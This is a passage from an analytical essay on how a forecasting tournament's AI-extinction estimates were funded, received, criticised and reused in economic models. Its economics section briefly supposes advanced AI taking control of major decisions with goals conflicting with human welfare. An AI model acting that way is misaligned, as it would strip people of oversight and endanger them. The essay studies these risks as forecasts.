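That is more than half of what FRI spent on salaries and benefits in 2024. The director may think punishment is unlikely and still feel some pressure to soften the result. If the funder never intended to punish anyone, it will renew the grant either way, so an outsider can't tell from the records whether the director softened the result.

FRI could not easily have changed the tournament's medians once the forecasts were in, but it has much more freedom in choosing what to study next. As of September 2024, for example, it had not repeated its "1 in X" experiment with superforecasters or experts. An institute worried about its funding might avoid a study that could make its low estimates far lower. There is no evidence that FRI held back for this reason, but a list of grants would not show whether it had.

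Anonymous interviews with grantees would be more informative than their grant histories, as would comparing researchers who depend on the same funder but differ in job security. FRI's leaders are unusually secure. Tetlock is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and takes no salary from FRI, and Karger also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Both would still have jobs if Coefficient Giving stopped paying, but a junior researcher on a one-year grant might not.

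## How critics, skeptics and defenders used the results

Most people who cite the tournament's estimates don't mention who paid for them. Journalists and bloggers argued over which group to believe, and economists later used the 0.38% estimate in their models. Few published sources seem to argue that this low estimate clears Open Philanthropy of paying for alarming results, and the funder's accusers have mostly ignored the estimate too.

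### The first reactions

On July 10, 2023, The Economist published *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, which described superforecasters as "more optimistic about the future than AI experts". The article also quoted the May 2023 open letter on extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, organized that letter and lists the article in its newsroom. It probably does so because the article quotes the letter, but a group that wanted to hide low estimates of AI risk wouldn't send readers to an article about them.

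Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarizes the story in a few sentences, quoting both groups' figures for AI catastrophe and extinction from The Economist. It calls the research only "a study" and doesn't name FRI or a funder, so readers who learned the figures there had no reason to connect them with Open Philanthropy.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whose own estimate of the risk was far above both medians, took the results more personally. In passages of his post that readers quoted in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat." He thinks it is sometimes fine to disagree with experts who don't understand statistics or prediction, but that superforecasters are good at both. The post also came out as a podcast episode, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction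 Tournament* (2023).

Alexander barely changed his estimate anyway. He thought many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. He had already heard and rejected the reasons the superforecasters gave. He also pointed out that superforecasters and experts had seen each other's estimates and refused to change their own, and he took this as support for keeping his.

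Alexander's first reason is the best, and McCluskey's experience in the tournament supports it. However, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had each read a long argument for concern, and their final median was still only 1%. Alexander's last reason is more of a joke than an argument, since two groups that ignore each other's evidence may both be making a mistake. He was also too generous in calling the tournament a "correctly incentivized" poll of the world's top experts. No money depended on the participants' own long-run estimates, and the 3% figure came from only 29 AI experts.

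He suggested a compromise: act on the consensus but still report one's own estimate. Reporting an adjusted estimate would lead other people to count the same evidence twice. If Alexander moved halfway toward the tournament's median and a reader then averaged his new number with that median, the tournament would get three-quarters of the weight.

Several participants replied to the post. One, who dropped out early, said that having to answer about 60 questions on possible disasters felt "a bit like a push poll," a survey designed to plant an idea. A funder hoping for alarm would want that effect, though the superforecasters' answers suggest it was weak. A biology expert reported failing to persuade superforecasters that biological catastrophes were likelier than they thought, partly because of the policy on information hazards. If other experts had the same trouble, that policy, which FRI's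 funders wanted, may have kept some estimates of biological risk down.

### The case against both numbers

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject both the low estimate and the high one in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They call the tournament "the most elaborate and well-executed x-risk forecasting exercise conducted to date." They praise its transparency and thank Karger for comments on a draft, but don't mention its funders.

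Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways. Insurers count similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and the tournament's participants disagreed widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1%, while another quarter gave numbers that look like zero on FRI's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons were the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

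A good track record doesn't help much, in their view, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a number below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one event in a hundred is rare enough for this habit to matter. On those events the average Brier penalty is 0.01² ÷ 3, so over all events it is

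0.01 × 0.01² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0000003

The difference between the forecasters is so small that luck on the other questions hides it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. A test of only very rare events could be much shorter. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If those forecasts were right, the chance of seeing no events would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable." But the tournament's 38 resolved questions were not such a test, and someone who is good at judging rare accidents may be bad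 at judging AI.

If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse. (FRI's later review found the two groups about equally accurate.) They suspect that even the superforecasters' estimates are too high, since the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and may attract people who already worry about extinction. They write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist. That puts their threshold near 0.015%, so they wouldn't call the superforecasters' median of 0.38% optimistic either, since it is about 25 times higher.

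Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They think such restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. One reader asked how they could be so confident about this if nobody can estimate the risk. They partly answer this in a footnote to the essay, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't show that the risk is low or that restrictions would raise it.

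TechFreedom, a think tank wary of regulating technology, invited Kapoor to discuss the argument on its Tech Policy Podcast. The show notes summarize his view of extinction estimates as "your guess is as good as anyone's." Opponents of regulation can use this argument more safely than the 0.38% figure, because anyone who cites that figure as reassurance has to accept that it might be roughly right, and a 0.38% chance of extinction still implies a large number of expected deaths.

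### Thirty million expected deaths

With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' median implies

0.0038 × 8,000,000,000 = 30,400,000 expected deaths

This is an average over possible futures, and AI kills everyone in about four out of every 1,000 of them. The total leaves out smaller disasters. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe short of extinction at roughly 1.75% (2.13% − 0.38%). Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, which adds at least 14 million expected deaths.

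People worried about AI usually put the experts' number first. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that experts estimated a 3% chance of extinction "on average, while superforecasters put it at just 0.38%." (Both figures are medians.) Others reject the lower number. In the online dialogue *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, one speaker suspects that superforecasters who give such low percentages "aren't really answering the actual question." But even 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths. If that is enough to justify more work on AI safety, people who favor that work don't need to show that the estimate is too low.

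The total is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. The table also shows the total if the tournament's percentage format had inflated the superforecasters' answer a thousandfold, and the total based on the public's answer when FRI asked for odds.

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 240 million |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 30.4 million |
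| Superforecasters, if inflated a thousandfold | About 1 in 260,000 | About 30,000 |
| Public, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | About 270 |

The calculation also omits what any policy would achieve. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an action would change the risk. People who agree on the superforecasters' 0.38% could still disagree about that. The 0.38% presumably already allows for the precautions the superforecasters expected people to take, so it isn't the risk of doing nothing. Suppose a $1 billion program removed one-hundredth of the 0.38%. It would save 304,000 lives on average, at about $3,300 each. If it removed one part in 100,000, it would save 304 lives on average, at about $3.3 million each.

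Counting future generations makes the stakes far larger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Thorstad, the philosopher who wanted outside judges for Open Philanthropy's contest, has other objections. *David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, includes a discussion of population dynamics. Prevention is worth less if the future population turns out to be smaller than its advocates assume. This objection applies equally to the 3% and 0.38% forecasts, but not to the total of 30 million, which counts only people alive now.

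### The 0.38% in economics and risk analysis

By 2026 the superforecasters' median had become a standard number to plug into a model. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use it for a scenario that they call "Nothing Ever Changes." They cite a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and not FRI's report. To reproduce the number, they assume a 20% chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives and a 10% chance that it then takes control of major decisions. After a takeover, there is a 10% chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, there is a 10% chance that they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them:

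0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0038

The match is exact because Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that would produce it, and they warn readers not to attribute these inputs to the superforecasters. They also count permanent human disempowerment as doom, while the tournament's 0.38% covered only extinction.

They then ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. Let W₀ be the value of the future without an AI takeover, and Wₐ its value if AI takes over, stays friendly and speeds up growth. If p is the chance that the takeover kills everyone immediately, the planner should accept it only if

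(1 − p) × Wₐ ≥ W₀

The highest acceptable p is therefore 1 − W₀/Wₐ. In one of the paper's main examples, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but the planner thinks extra consumption soon stops adding much to people's welfare. The friendly future is then worth only slightly more than the ordinary one, so the limit on p is about 0.28%. (The paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) If the value of extra consumption declines more slowly, so that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the limit is 45%.

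The superforecasters' 0.38% is the overall chance of doom, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.28% limit, which applies to a takeover that is already happening. "Nothing Ever Changes" gives a takeover only a 2% chance, so the chance of doom once one happens is 0.38% ÷ 2% = 19%, and more than half of that is immediate. The first planner would refuse by a wide margin, while the second would accept. The decision therefore depends much more on how people value extra wealth than on whether the overall chance of doom is 0.38% or 3%.

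Growiec and Prettner conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on AI safety, and that the world currently spends far too little. Open Philanthropy's staff would presumably agree, but the grant the paper acknowledges came from Poland's National Science Centre. Researchers can evidently reach this conclusion without funding from the donors whom Weiss-Blatt and Sacks accuse.

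*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a major Open Philanthropy grantee, cites the 0.38%. Lohn objects that a single probability mixes up evidence and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But the three hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure "Belief" and the higher one "Plausibility."

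By the same reasoning, 0.38% could describe very different states of mind. One forecaster might be 99.62% certain that AI won't cause extinction. Another might have almost no evidence and assign 0.038% of their confidence to extinction and 9.962% to survival, leaving the other 90% unassigned. Extinction's share of the assigned confidence is still 0.38%, but extinction is about 90% plausible. Lohn presumes that the median superforecaster's certainty of extinction was well below 0.38% and would like to know how far below.

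It would have been useful for FRI to ask for a plausibility figure, but the figure could easily mislead policymakers, because a high number may mean only that nobody knows much about the subject. They also couldn't use it to set spending on prevention without deciding how to treat that ignorance, and they would probably disagree about that as much as they do about the original probability.

### The extinction debate of autumn 2026

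In September 2026 the argument over extinction estimates became front-page news after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger had helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund when it backed the tournament. His estimate is over 300 times the superforecasters' 0.03% for 2050, despite covering a shorter period.

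Other prominent researchers backed him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The headline presents this as support for an extinction warning, but people could lose control of AI and survive. The tournament's definitions distinguished between those outcomes, which is one reason its numbers are hard to use in this debate.

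Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about policy. He recalls planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast how much computing power the world would want. Their forecasts might have been accurate and still useless, because they hadn't considered that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. For estimates of AI risk, Harford turned to Tetlock's newer project, FRI's dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The models' forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Harford likes that the models also forecast smaller disasters, which people can observe and which might reveal something about the larger ones.

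### Who uses the tournament to argue about money

Both those who allege funder bias and those who deny it can cite the tournament. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten was "shocked, shocked" that people with careers in existential risk gave higher estimates than superforecasters did. The commenter wrote that either their worries had brought them into the field or they now "need to keep food on the table," but admitted to not being quite that cynical. This version of the "doom funding" charge is consistent with the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, because their jobs don't depend on the answer.

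The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times. If money from AI safety donors had inflated the AI experts' estimates, we might expect a wider gap on AI, since the study of nuclear war began long before those donors were involved. The similar gaps suggest that specialists in a danger tend to worry about it whoever pays them. The comparison is rough, because FRI recruited some of its nuclear experts through the same networks, and the gap on engineered pathogens was far larger.

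The better-known accusers don't seem to have made even this argument. Andreessen's essay came out before the results, and Wang's article on FRI left out the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to combining the tournament with a theory of bias, but they blame the kind of people who join these communities and the social pressure inside them, not grants.

Open Philanthropy's spokespeople used different arguments when they answered Politico and Roytburg. Schukraft praised the tournament but had no reason to present it as proof of the funder's tolerance, since he knew Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for it. The claim that Open Philanthropy did pay may have spread mainly because it makes a better story.

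Defenders could instead cite the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, which Open Philanthropy did fund. But these participants were picked for their skepticism, so everyone, including the funder, expected a low estimate. The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report would be a better example, because its reviewers are not known to have been picked for their skepticism.
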